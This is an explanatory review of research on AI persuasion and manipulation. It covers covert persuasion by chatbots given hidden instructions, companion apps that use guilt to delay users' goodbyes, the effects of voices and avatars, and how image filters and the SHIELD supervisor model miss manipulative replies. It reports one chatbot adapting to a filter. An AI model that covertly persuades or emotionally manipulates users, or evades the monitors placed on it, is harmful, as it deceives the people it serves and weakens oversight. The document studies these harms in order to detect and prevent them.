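Nobody in the DeepMind studies talked to an honest chatbot, so Gemini's advantage over the cards could come from its hidden goal or simply from answering people's questions. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy" instead of "manipulative efficacy". The study by Sabour and colleagues was much smaller, but it included a neutral chatbot, so it gives better evidence about the effect of a hidden aim.

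### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the influence took place, which everyday use does not guarantee. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

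For one group, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had to be brief, and could do this at most once per conversation and only when the subject came up naturally, such as during a discussion of jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

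Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in an imaginary referendum on paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. They had not planned the 1% estimate in advance, and its margin of error runs from −1.6% to 3.7%, so the real effect on votes could be zero.

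One reason for the small effect is that conversations rarely gave the chatbot a chance to mention basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of them, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, despite the researchers' efforts to make mentions more likely. They had chosen a subject that touches on many everyday concerns, and when only a third of the group had seen a mention after five weeks, they added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform.

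Lack of openings explains only part of the result, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people it reached in this way, the average effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

This matches the overall effect, apart from rounding. It also means that covert arguments moved the people they reached only about a fifth as far as the open conversation did. The covert arguments took up a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open one. Receiving more of them did not seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds more.

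Users in the covert group also found their chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot did, and they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were around 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group did not use the chatbot significantly less during the study, when everyone was being paid for regular use. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would face a dilemma, because stronger persuasion would be easier to detect and would drive more customers away.

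### Why the effects differ so much

Hidden aims shifted advice about emotional problems by around 30 percentage points in one experiment, while eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted a political choice by about one point in another. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in the task and in how much it mattered to participants.

People give way more easily when they have nothing at stake. The participants in Sabour and colleagues' study had no stake in the imaginary user's problem and perhaps no firm opinion about it. The DeepMind studies allow a rough comparison between actions that cost money and actions that don't, because participants believed they could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus, which was $3 in the US. Talking to Gemini made people more likely to sign a petition that matched its goal than reading the cards did, but not significantly more likely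 to donate money. In the supplements study, it changed some people's views but did not make them significantly more willing to pay for a trial or consult an adviser. In the investment study, however, people who had talked to Gemini were more likely to stake a bonus of up to $1 on their strategy.

Participants in India strengthened their views about policies and supplements less often than those in the UK and US, but they were more willing to act on them. An experiment that measures only opinions can therefore overestimate or underestimate what people will do.

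Timing also matters. The researchers measured the effect of Jessie's reply within ten minutes, and that of the open political conversation immediately after it ended. They measured the effect of the covert arguments in a survey that might be days or weeks later. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. This group was not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned to check four weeks later whether the effects lasted, but they cancelled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small, so it is not known how much of the 21% would have remained.

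In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Covert influence can evidently last if people have a full conversation with the chatbot about the subject.

The studies also differ in who decided that the chatbot should manipulate. In the experiments on advice and politics, researchers wrote the instructions, so the results show what a company could achieve if it wanted to. Only the audit of goodbyes found commercial apps manipulating users without prompting from researchers. The experiment with Jessie tested replies based on what those apps had produced, so it is the closest match to what companion users encounter, though its outcome was the least serious.

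The weak result for covert politics is therefore only partly reassuring about companion apps. Manipulative replies to a goodbye might not be much more frequent than mentions of basic income. If 12% to 23% of conversations contain a goodbye and 37% of the replies are manipulative, such replies would occur in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. But the political chatbot used brief arguments, had to wait for a suitable subject, and needed to change opinions lastingly. A companion app can time an upgrade offer for an emotional moment, and the user can buy with one tap. None of these four teams measured how often people buy something at such a moment.

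## Do voices, faces and images make the influence stronger?

Chatbots can have a strong influence with typed words alone. Jessie kept people in a conversation with a line of text, and some companion apps only promise a selfie, in text, when a user is leaving. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people typed to an AI or a skilled human persuader without knowing which, and the AI was more persuasive. A voice, a face or a picture would have to add to that already considerable effect.

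### What a fair test would look like

To find out what a voice adds, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read or hear the same words, then record what they do next. Suppose a chatbot offers a sticker set to some students in a typed sentence and to others by saying the same sentence in a warm voice. If 12% of the readers and 18% of the listeners buy the set, the voice has added six percentage points. The researchers would need roughly 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need more groups to separate the effect of a voice from that of a face.

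It is hard to keep the words the same, because people talk back. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, present Deskmate, a program that adds a moving avatar to the voice mode of an ordinary service such as ChatGPT. Researchers can show the avatar to some participants and hide it from others without altering the service. But someone who sees a face may say different things and so receive different replies. An experiment with Deskmate would therefore measure a combined effect:

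Total effect = effect of seeing the avatar + effect of the changes it causes in the conversation

Hamada and Gu point out that isolating the effect of an avatar requires fixed content, such as a recording that every participant hears. That comparison is necessary for finding out why a face matters. But anyone deciding whether companion apps should have faces would mainly need to know the total effect, since removing the face would also undo the changes it causes in the conversation. Hamada and Gu have built their avatar tool but have not yet tested whether the avatar influences anyone.

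A fair test also needs to measure behaviour, because ratings and opinions can predict it poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares 15 combinations of AI models and instructions. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a further experiment, the strategies that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (r = 0.85) but were no better at changing behaviour (r = −0.16). A voice that people rate as warm or convincing might therefore have little effect on what they buy or disclose.

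None of the main experiments on voices and faces both kept the wording the same across conditions and measured real behaviour, but they still give some idea of how large the effects might be.

### Four weeks of typing or talking

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI compared text with voices. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Some typed, some heard a neutral voice and some heard a more engaging one. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or whatever they liked.

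Neither voice significantly affected loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it, and nor did the type of conversation.

Outcomes were more closely related to the amount of use. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but some chose to use it longer. These heavier users had consistently worse outcomes, whether they typed or spoke. This doesn't show that the extra use harmed them, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to longer use. Lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to have higher emotional dependence and more problematic use.

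If the three modes had equal numbers of people, about 327 each, a simple comparison of two modes would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. A large average effect of voice is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. Voice may also affect some people strongly, which an average would hide.

The trial also falls short of the ideal test because the wording was not held constant. Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and its users behaved differently across the conditions. The four outcomes came from questionnaires and have more to do with emotional overreliance than with manipulation, because ChatGPT had no hidden aim. An engaging voice might not affect loneliness but could still help sell an upgrade.

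The final sample was also unusually cooperative. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) excluded most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, for reasons such as missed daily tasks, missing surveys or too little use. They also excluded 29 people who typed despite being assigned a voice. People who disliked talking aloud to a computer may have dropped out before the end.

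Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whom people want to confide in. The share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (Participants could choose both.) The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among those who had discussed personal subjects and 9.5 points among those who had talked about whatever they liked, but it did not rise among those who had discussed non-personal subjects.

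Typed conversation can shift this preference quickly. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants typed for five minutes about an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had chatted with the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a person. These are stated preferences, and fewer people would choose an AI over a friend than over a stranger. A rule that restricted only expressive voices would not address this kind of influence.

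### A talking character and a text chatbot with the same facts

The strongest evidence that a voice and a face can change choices comes from an experiment about packaging. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 people in the US chose between two products in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. Most participants then talked to a chatbot about sustainability for at least five minutes, and everyone made the four choices again.

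Four groups each spoke aloud with a different visible character: a beluga whale describing changes in the Arctic, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and a sixth had no conversation. All five chatbots had the same environmental facts.

| Group | Average rise in low-packaging choices, out of 4 | Adjusted difference from text chatbot, choices | Adjusted difference from text chatbot, attitudes (1–7) |
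|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | – | – |
| No conversation | 0.57 | About 0 | About 0 |

Comparing the unnamed woman with the text chatbot is the best test of the voice and face, because the two had closely matched instructions. The other characters also argued in different ways, such as the whale's first-person account of its home. The unnamed woman led people to choose, on average, 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than the text chatbot did. That is four more among the 40 choices made by ten people. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.67, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

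The text chatbot did no better than no conversation. This is surprising given how persuasive typed AI has been elsewhere, but this chatbot did little to persuade people. It was supposed to have an ordinary conversation about sustainability, and it used most of its facts only if someone asked.

The experiment doesn't show whether the voice or the face made the difference, since the characters had both. Participants also spoke instead of typing. People can usually say more in five minutes than they can type, so those who talked to the unnamed woman may have heard more about packaging. The total effect would still be real, but her expression and tone of voice might have had little to do with it.

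The choices were also hypothetical, and the low-packaging option never cost more. Even people who had no conversation made greener choices the second time, perhaps because the survey had made the researchers' interests fairly obvious. A talking character may have made people more eager to please.

None of the conversations significantly changed how much of a bonus participants pledged to a climate cause, or how willing they were to share climate information. Pledges ranged from about 2 percentage points below those of the group that had no conversation to 1 point above. Similarly, in DeepMind's studies of Gemini on public policy, people were more easily moved to sign a petition than to give up money. It is therefore risky to infer what companion app users would actually spend from their choices on a screen. But a company could steer people between equally priced brands without getting them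 to spend more, and the packaging experiment is more directly relevant to that.

About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only the beluga group still made significantly more low-packaging choices than the group without a conversation, with a difference of 0.66. Some participants had repeated their conversation in the meantime, so this does not show that the effect of a single conversation lasts two months. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also could not establish that the beluga worked better than every other character.

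### More expressive agents get better ratings

*Talking Surveys* (2025) cites 2007 work by Yee and colleagues in which adding a human face to an interface tended to improve people's interactions and attitudes. More recent experiments have separated the effects of voices, faces and gestures more carefully, but they still mostly measure what people report on questionnaires.

In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a simulation of themselves 30 years older. Participants described their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph, which an image generator altered to make them look older. The language model Claude 4 wrote a life story for the older self and played that character for about seven to ten minutes. Some participants read its messages, some heard it in a clone of their own voice, and some saw their aged face speaking with that voice. A comparison group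 talked to a neutral voice that did not play a future self.

All three versions made participants feel more connected to their future selves than the neutral voice did. On the paper's main measure, the adjusted gain was 0.60 for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the talking face. The face produced the largest gain in how vividly people could imagine themselves in old age (1.08, compared with 0.86 for text). But none of the differences between the three formats was significant, and participants did not rate any format as significantly more persuasive than the others.

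The study by Albrecht and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that the effects do not depend on the format. It had 92 participants, 23 per group. Groups of that size can reliably reveal a difference between two formats only if it is larger than about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a large advantage for a voice or a face. The text group also saw the aged portrait, so the experiment had no condition without a picture.

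The groups also talked about different subjects. More than half of the content in the text group concerned careers, while people who heard a voice or saw a face spent more time on questions such as the meaning of life. Hamada and Gu describe this complication, which could itself matter for manipulation. If speaking aloud leads people to more intimate subjects, a company could learn more about them even if the chatbot were no more persuasive.

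Albrecht and colleagues also cite the trial by Fang and colleagues as evidence that voices brought benefits that faded with longer use. The revised paper on that trial reports no significant effect of voice.

Expressive speech had much clearer effects on ratings in a virtual classroom. In *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (Wan, Song and Yang, 2026), 36 students wearing headsets questioned a virtual teacher about multimedia communication. The teacher spoke in either a uniform voice or one with pauses and changes of pitch, speed and volume, and made either simple default gestures or gestures that fitted its explanation. Each student tried all four combinations.

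On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the teacher's usefulness at −0.95 when its speech and gestures were both plain, and at 1.25 when both were expressive. Expressive speech alone raised the rating to 0.55, and expressive gestures alone to 0.20. Speech also contributed more than gesture to the feeling of being with a real teacher, although even the best version scored fairly low on this.

Wan and colleagues did not test whether the students learned more. Because each student tried every version, many could probably tell which one the researchers had improved. The words also varied, since students asked their own questions and the expressive voice added fillers such as "umm". The language model inserted markers that made the speech program pause, and one student said the pauses made the teacher seem to be thinking while it spoke. A companion app could use the same technique to make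 a sales pitch sound like a spontaneous thought.

Other systems have used voices without testing what they add. PAIR had a voice and coloured light but no text-only version for comparison. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes 24 people who debated with an AI aloud, and their views moved significantly more than those of people who had an unrelated conversation. But these participants could also read a transcript, and the main comparison was between persuasion and no persuasion, not between speech and text.

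### Stickers, emoji and other pictures

No experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot's stickers change what people buy, donate, disclose or agree to. The tests of PEGS measured only how empathetic its stickers seemed to onlookers. The closest thing to a direct test is an older study of emoji, *SentEmojiBot* (2021), in which adding relevant emoji to a chatbot's replies raised their empathy ratings by 9.8% compared with text alone. This suggests that small pictures can make a reply seem kinder, but it doesn't establish that they make a sales pitch more effective.

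Evidence from banking suggests that a picture can influence what people do with real money. Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier research in which bank customers who saw an aged image of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. If 100 out of 1,000 customers would otherwise have contributed, 116 would have done so after seeing the picture. The picture showed the customer's own face and encouraged saving, so the result can't be transferred to a cartoon bear that encourages spending, but it is a reason not to dismiss pictures as decoration.

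A more emotional presentation does not always raise more money. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight text chatbots asked people to donate to charity. The chatbots differed in attitude (such as how optimistic they sounded), authority and style of reasoning. These differences did not significantly affect whether people donated. Only attitude was related to how much they gave, and the effect was small.

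People did give more if they felt more empathy for the situation, or felt closer to the chatbot and trusted it more. This is a correlation, and generous people may be quicker to feel all of these things. Still, it suggests that an emotional style matters less than whether it moves the person. A sticker could fail in the same way if the student finds it cute but doesn't care whether the bear is happy.

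A direct test would be fairly simple. A chatbot could send everyone the same sympathetic sentence and the same offer of a sticker set, with a picture of a hugging bear, a picture of a plain box or no picture. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group bought the stickers. If more people bought them after seeing the bear than the box, researchers could add a group that saw the bear only after deciding whether to buy, to check whether the earlier comfort was responsible.

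### How a voice or face might increase influence

One possible mechanism is social presence, the sense of being with someone. People who feel this may follow ordinary social rules, such as answering questions and not leaving abruptly. Many of the people Jessie kept in conversation did respond politely, even in text, and a voice or face could strengthen that habit.

The evidence that social presence changes behaviour is mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an earlier study in which human-like cues increased social presence, which made people more likely to comply with a chatbot. They also cite an experiment in which a virtual body increased presence but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. Wan and colleagues showed that expressive speech and gesture raise social presence, but they did not test whether this made students more likely to follow the teacher's advice.

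A talking character might seem more credible than a text chatbot, but credibility doesn't explain why all four characters did better than text in product choices. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn measured credibility by asking participants to rate the chatbot's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise. These ratings statistically accounted for about a quarter of the whale's advantage over text, and for almost none of the advantage of the Greta Thunberg likeness, which was the largest. Participants gave the ratings after making their choices, so the choices could have influenced the ratings.

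Emotional contagion means catching a feeling from someone else, and a chatbot can apparently cause it without a voice or a face. In *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014), people chatted for seven minutes with text programs that had different emotional profiles. The profile most strongly affected the changes in feeling that users reported, and those changes matched the program's emotional tone. A sad voice may spread sadness more effectively than a sad sentence, but the experiment used only text, so it did not compare the two. It also did not test whether the change in mood affected any later decision.

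Voices and gestures may also work by directing attention. Students in the virtual classroom reported paying more attention to important information when the teacher was expressive, and one said that its gestures helped them refocus after drifting off. No memory test or eye tracking confirmed these reports. If the effect is real, a company could use it to sell, for example by having an avatar slow down and point when it mentions a discount, then rush through the renewal terms in a flat voice. Every word of the offer could be accurate, and a transcript would not show the difference in delivery.

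## Does an explicit-content filter stop emotional manipulation?

In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could exploit PEGS, their sticker-sending chatbot, to manipulate users' emotions. As a safeguard, they offer NSFW ("not safe for work") detection, in which a classifier blocks sexual or otherwise explicit pictures. This filter checks only what a sticker shows, so it can miss one that manipulates the recipient's emotions without being explicit.

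The paper's main text reports no test of the filter, and the short description that Zhang and colleagues posted with the code for their project page doesn't mention it. They may have meant the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, the image generator in PEGS. Research on other systems shows how such filters work and how often they make mistakes.

### From a picture to a score

The filter in an early version of Stable Diffusion is a simple example. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructs how it worked from the public code. After the generator draws a picture, a model called CLIP converts it into a vector. CLIP gives similar vectors to a picture and a text about the same thing, so the filter can compare the picture with stored vectors for 17 unsafe concepts:

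Similarity = (v · c) / (‖v‖ × ‖c‖)

Here v is the picture's vector and c is the vector of a concept. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter discards the picture if its similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold. If the picture resembles one of a few especially sensitive concepts, the filter lowers the other thresholds.

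Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with two numbers per vector shows the calculation. Suppose the vector for nudity is (0, 1) and its threshold is 0.7. A picture of a hugging bear with the vector (12, 5) has a similarity of 5/13, or about 0.38, so it passes. An explicit picture with the vector (3, 4) has a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8, so the filter blocks it.

Many filters replace the stored concepts with a small network trained on labelled pictures. *SafeVision* (2025) describes one that turns the CLIP vector into a score between 0 and 1. The paper used a score above 0.8 as the threshold for NSFW. Another filter, NudeNet, detects particular body parts. The more recent LlavaGuard is a language model that accepts images and can follow a company's own policy on what to block.

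### How often filters are wrong

A filter's sensitivity is the share of harmful pictures it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. Lowering the filter's threshold for flagging a picture usually raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on 683 sexual images and 371 harmless ones. Their company sells one of the filters, also called KidsNanny, and they ran the test themselves. The error rates below are calculated from their reported results.

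| Filter | Sexual images missed | Harmless images wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 59% | 7% |
| AdamCodd | 32% | 29% |
| Freepik | 24% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 22% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 17% | 25% |
| KidsNanny | 11% | 33% |

In ordinary use, the filters would wrongly block a much smaller share of images. The test images come from a collection built by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the harmless ones often resembled explicit material. Every filter in the comparison allowed about 99% of 11,685 pictures without people in them, so a picture of a hugging bear would almost certainly pass.

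A company can combine filters to catch more explicit images. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, excluded every image that at least one of three classifiers flagged, accepting the loss of some harmless images in order to miss fewer explicit ones. This removed 1.19 million images and left 118.6 million.

The table's figures illustrate this trade-off. If Falconsai and NudeNet made their mistakes independently, only 0.59 × 0.22, or 13%, of the sexual images would get past both. But at least one of them would wrongly block 1 − (0.93 × 0.49), or 54%, of the harmless images in this difficult test. Losing that many harmless images is acceptable for someone assembling millions of training pictures, and perhaps for a chatbot that sends stickers, since a user who doesn't receive a sticker still gets the kind sentence.

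Filters may be less reliable on stickers than on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the image collection that Panchal and colleagues used. It reports that Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.833 for sexual content in real-world images but 0.727 in AI-generated ones. Several filters often missed nudity in an artistic style but rarely in realistic pictures. Most stickers are drawings, so a company would need to test its filter on stickers before relying on it.

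Some filters also classify different images as unsafe than people do. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched their final labels 59.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for Moderation API, a newer service. Part of this gap may exist because Stable Diffusion's filter mainly detects sexual content, while the people were judging safety in general.

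### Identical stickers with different aims

Even a filter that recognised every explicit image would not solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. The student who failed her exam received the same picture of a hugging bear whether the chatbot was meant to comfort her or sell her a sticker set. The picture was manipulative because of the surrounding conversation, its timing and the chatbot's purpose, none of which is visible in the image itself.

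Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot sends 1,000 identical stickers of a hugging bear. It sends 900 to comfort people and 100 to delay people who have just said goodbye. A filter that receives only the picture gives it the same score every time, so it must either pass all 1,000 or block all 1,000. Blocking some of them at random doesn't help either:

| Decision | Manipulative stickers stopped | Comforting stickers lost | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions |
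|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Block one in five at random | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 20% | 80% | 74% |
| Block all | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% in every row, as they would with random guessing. The filter that passes everything is right 90% of the time, so a company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for a safeguard that stops no manipulation.

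A better image classifier would have the same limit. More training data or a larger model can help a filter identify what a picture shows, but here the filter already identifies the bear correctly.

In practice, a chatbot's stickers vary. PEGS-Gen, the version of PEGS that draws its own pictures, might produce a slightly different bear each time. Such differences help a filter only if they are related to the chatbot's aim. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

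Odds of manipulation after seeing the picture = odds before × (share of manipulative stickers with this picture / share of comforting stickers with this picture)

If every sticker shows the same bear, the picture doesn't change the odds, which stay at 100 manipulative stickers to 900 comforting ones. Now suppose that 40 of the manipulative stickers show a crying bear, as do 90 of the comforting ones, because the chatbot sometimes mirrors a user's sadness. Crying bears are then four times as common among manipulative stickers as among comforting ones, but only 40 of the 130 crying bears, about 31%, are manipulative. A filter that blocked every crying bear would stop 40 attempts to delay people, but it would also remove 90 sympathetic stickers and miss the other 60 attempts.

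An explicit-content filter might be a reasonable compromise at first. But a chatbot rewarded for keeping people in the app could learn to send hugging bears instead of explicit content, and the filter would lose its only sign of manipulation. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained adapted to a filter in a similar way.

Some stickers contain words, which a filter can also check. Panchal and colleagues quote ShieldGemma 2's developers, who acknowledge that their image filter is limited because text can make a harmless-looking picture unsafe. KidsNanny addresses this problem by extracting any text and passing it to a language model. In a small test on images that were harmful mainly because of their words, it caught all 25 harmful images, while LlavaGuard caught 14. The test was about sexual content, but a company could give a similar system a rule against captions such as "Don't leave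 me". That rule would catch some of the crudest stickers, but it would also block the same caption when a user had asked for a melodramatic joke, and it would let through a bear without a caption.

Knowing when the chatbot sent the hug sticker would help more than seeing the picture alone, although a hug is also a normal way to say goodnight. An investigator could randomly send some departing users a hug and others a plain farewell, then compare how long they stay. If the hug delays people and the company rewards the chatbot for keeping them longer, that is good reason to suspect manipulation. No single picture could provide that evidence, and a single conversation probably couldn't either.

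An image filter also does nothing about manipulation in words or speech, such as Jessie's typed hint at "one more thing".

### Where an explicit-content filter helps

A filter can prevent some manipulation that uses sexual or shocking images. A companion app might send an unwanted sexual picture to embarrass a user into replying, or a picture of a badly injured animal to make a request for money harder to refuse. An explicit-content filter could block the sexual picture, and a filter that also covers graphic injuries could block the picture of the animal. Much of the harm in both cases comes from what the picture shows, so a classifier can work without information about the chatbot's aim.

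Filters also reduce accidents and abuse by users. Qu and colleagues cite a study in which image generators had a 16% to 51% chance of producing unsafe content when people deliberately tried to elicit it. A filter makes particular sense for PEGS because it draws with a modified generator that, before further training, focused on characters' bodies and costumes. Filtering could help prevent a child who asks for a hug from receiving an explicit cartoon.

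A filter's usefulness depends on what its developers built it to detect. Qu and colleagues sorted unsafe images into 11 categories based on the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The categories include sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment and deception, but not emotional manipulation. Four of the eight classifiers they tested, including NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter, did not cover self-harm. The best F1 score for self-harm images was 0.590, compared with 0.847 for sexual ones. Many explicit-content filters might therefore miss a picture of a companion hurting itself because the user is leaving, which would be extreme emotional pressure. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a filter's success with nudity is a poor guide to how well it detects other harmful images.

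The categories are also hard to apply. People who labelled pictures for the collection as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They would probably find it even harder to agree on which cute stickers are manipulative without reading the conversations.

Another limit is that a filter protects users mainly against images that the company doesn't want its chatbot to send. Blocking explicit pictures might remove bait such as the blurred "romantic" image in the complaint against Replika. However, a company that sells such pictures has little reason to block them, and a promise of an ordinary selfie could serve the same purpose.

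### Checks on the stickers and training conversations

Zhang and colleagues used two other checks to build the training data for PEGS. The first screened the sticker library. A model that can interpret images summarised each sticker, explained whether it was suitable for casual chat and answered yes or no. This could remove offensive or confusing pictures that an NSFW filter would allow. But the model judged each sticker before anyone had used it in a conversation, so it could approve a hugging bear that a chatbot later used to delay a user's goodbye.

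The screening also has less influence on a chatbot that generates its own stickers. PEGS-Ret retrieves existing stickers, so it can be limited to an approved collection. PEGS-Gen learned from approved stickers but can produce new ones that nobody has reviewed, so a filter on its output is more useful.

The manager agent, the program that supervised the simulated conversations, carried out the second check. It checked whether stickers fitted the conversation, limited their use, and looked for repetition and replies that were too long or too short. It could catch a birthday cake sticker sent in response to a death, or a listener who sent a sticker with every sentence. Unlike an image filter, it could take earlier messages into account, at least when deciding whether to end a conversation.

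A language model checked whether words and stickers matched. It was given a message and the emotion label of its sticker, and was instructed to look for a clear inconsistency. Suppose a chatbot answers a goodbye with "Please stay, I'll be so lonely" and adds a sticker. The check would flag a laughing bear because it contradicts the words, but a crying bear would pass, even though it makes the plea more convincing.

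A manager agent could in principle also check for emotional pressure. It would need access to the user's goodbye, a rule against trying to delay people, and the authority to block the reply. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to make the conversations coherent and natural. It supervised only the simulated speakers, so it does not check what PEGS sends to a real user.

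## Can a second model detect emotional manipulation in a conversation?

A supervisor model is a second model that reads a conversation and flags or interrupts harmful replies. Unlike an image filter, which receives only the hugging bear, it can take into account the goodbye that came before. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a supervisor model for companion chatbots. SHIELD is an ordinary language model with special instructions. It needs no extra training, so a developer could add it to an existing chatbot fairly easily.

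### What SHIELD catches

SHIELD receives a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and either stays silent or adds a warning. Its instructions describe five kinds of harm:

- over-attachment, such as a chatbot claiming real feelings or presenting itself as irreplaceable
- failure to keep boundaries, for instance when a user makes inappropriate advances
- role-play of abuse, coercion or crime
- manipulative engagement, such as using guilt to prolong a conversation
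- encouragement to withdraw from other people

Manipulative engagement is the closest of these to emotional manipulation. The others can happen without manipulation. For example, a chatbot may encourage someone to avoid her friends simply by agreeing with everything she writes.

Ben-Zion and colleagues used language models to write 100 test prompts. Ten were technical questions used as controls, and the rest tested for different kinds of harm, with 18 prompts for each. Some of these raised an emotional subject in a reasonable way, while others tried to provoke a bad reply. The researchers sent all 100 to five chatbots (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 1B, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout) and received 498 replies. A senior author with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the replies (12.9%) inappropriate.

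| | SHIELD warned | SHIELD stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate replies | 38 | 26 |
| Appropriate replies | 22 | 411 |

SHIELD correctly flagged 38 of 64 inappropriate replies, a sensitivity of 59.4%, and correctly passed 411 of 433 appropriate replies, a specificity of 94.9%. It failed to process one appropriate reply. With so few inappropriate replies, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 47% to 71%.

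Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced concerning replies from 12.9% to 5.2%. The 5.2% is the 26 concerning replies that SHIELD missed, out of 498 replies in total. But SHIELD adds a warning to a reply without removing it, so a user would still read the 38 concerning replies it caught. Nobody tested whether the warnings changed how users reacted.

The researchers also tried Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier, as the supervisor. It caught none of the 64 inappropriate replies. Because it also raised no false alarms, it still classified 87% of the replies correctly, compared with 90% for SHIELD. The paper doesn't explain the failure. Llama Guard 4 is trained to look for a set list of hazards, and SHIELD's instructions may have had little effect on it. In any case, a company can't assume that a standard safety classifier covers emotional manipulation.

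SHIELD caught more inappropriate replies when its instructions described the harms in more detail. It caught 59% with a definition of each harm, 47% with a few keywords for each, and 30% with only the names of the harms. But the shorter instructions produced fewer false alarms.

SHIELD's accuracy also depended on which chatbot it was supervising. It caught half of GPT-4.1's inappropriate replies and almost 80% of Gemma's. Gemma, by far the smallest of the five chatbots, accounted for more than half of the false alarms. On the other four, SHIELD's specificity ranged from about 95% to 100%. Because results varied this much between chatbots, a company would need to test a supervisor on its own chatbot.

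The test leaves SHIELD's value for companion apps uncertain. The "correct" answers are one person's judgements, and Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about proper boundaries for AI companions. They also tested general-purpose models rather than companion apps. They give no separate results for manipulative engagement, so SHIELD could have caught most of the manipulative replies or very few.

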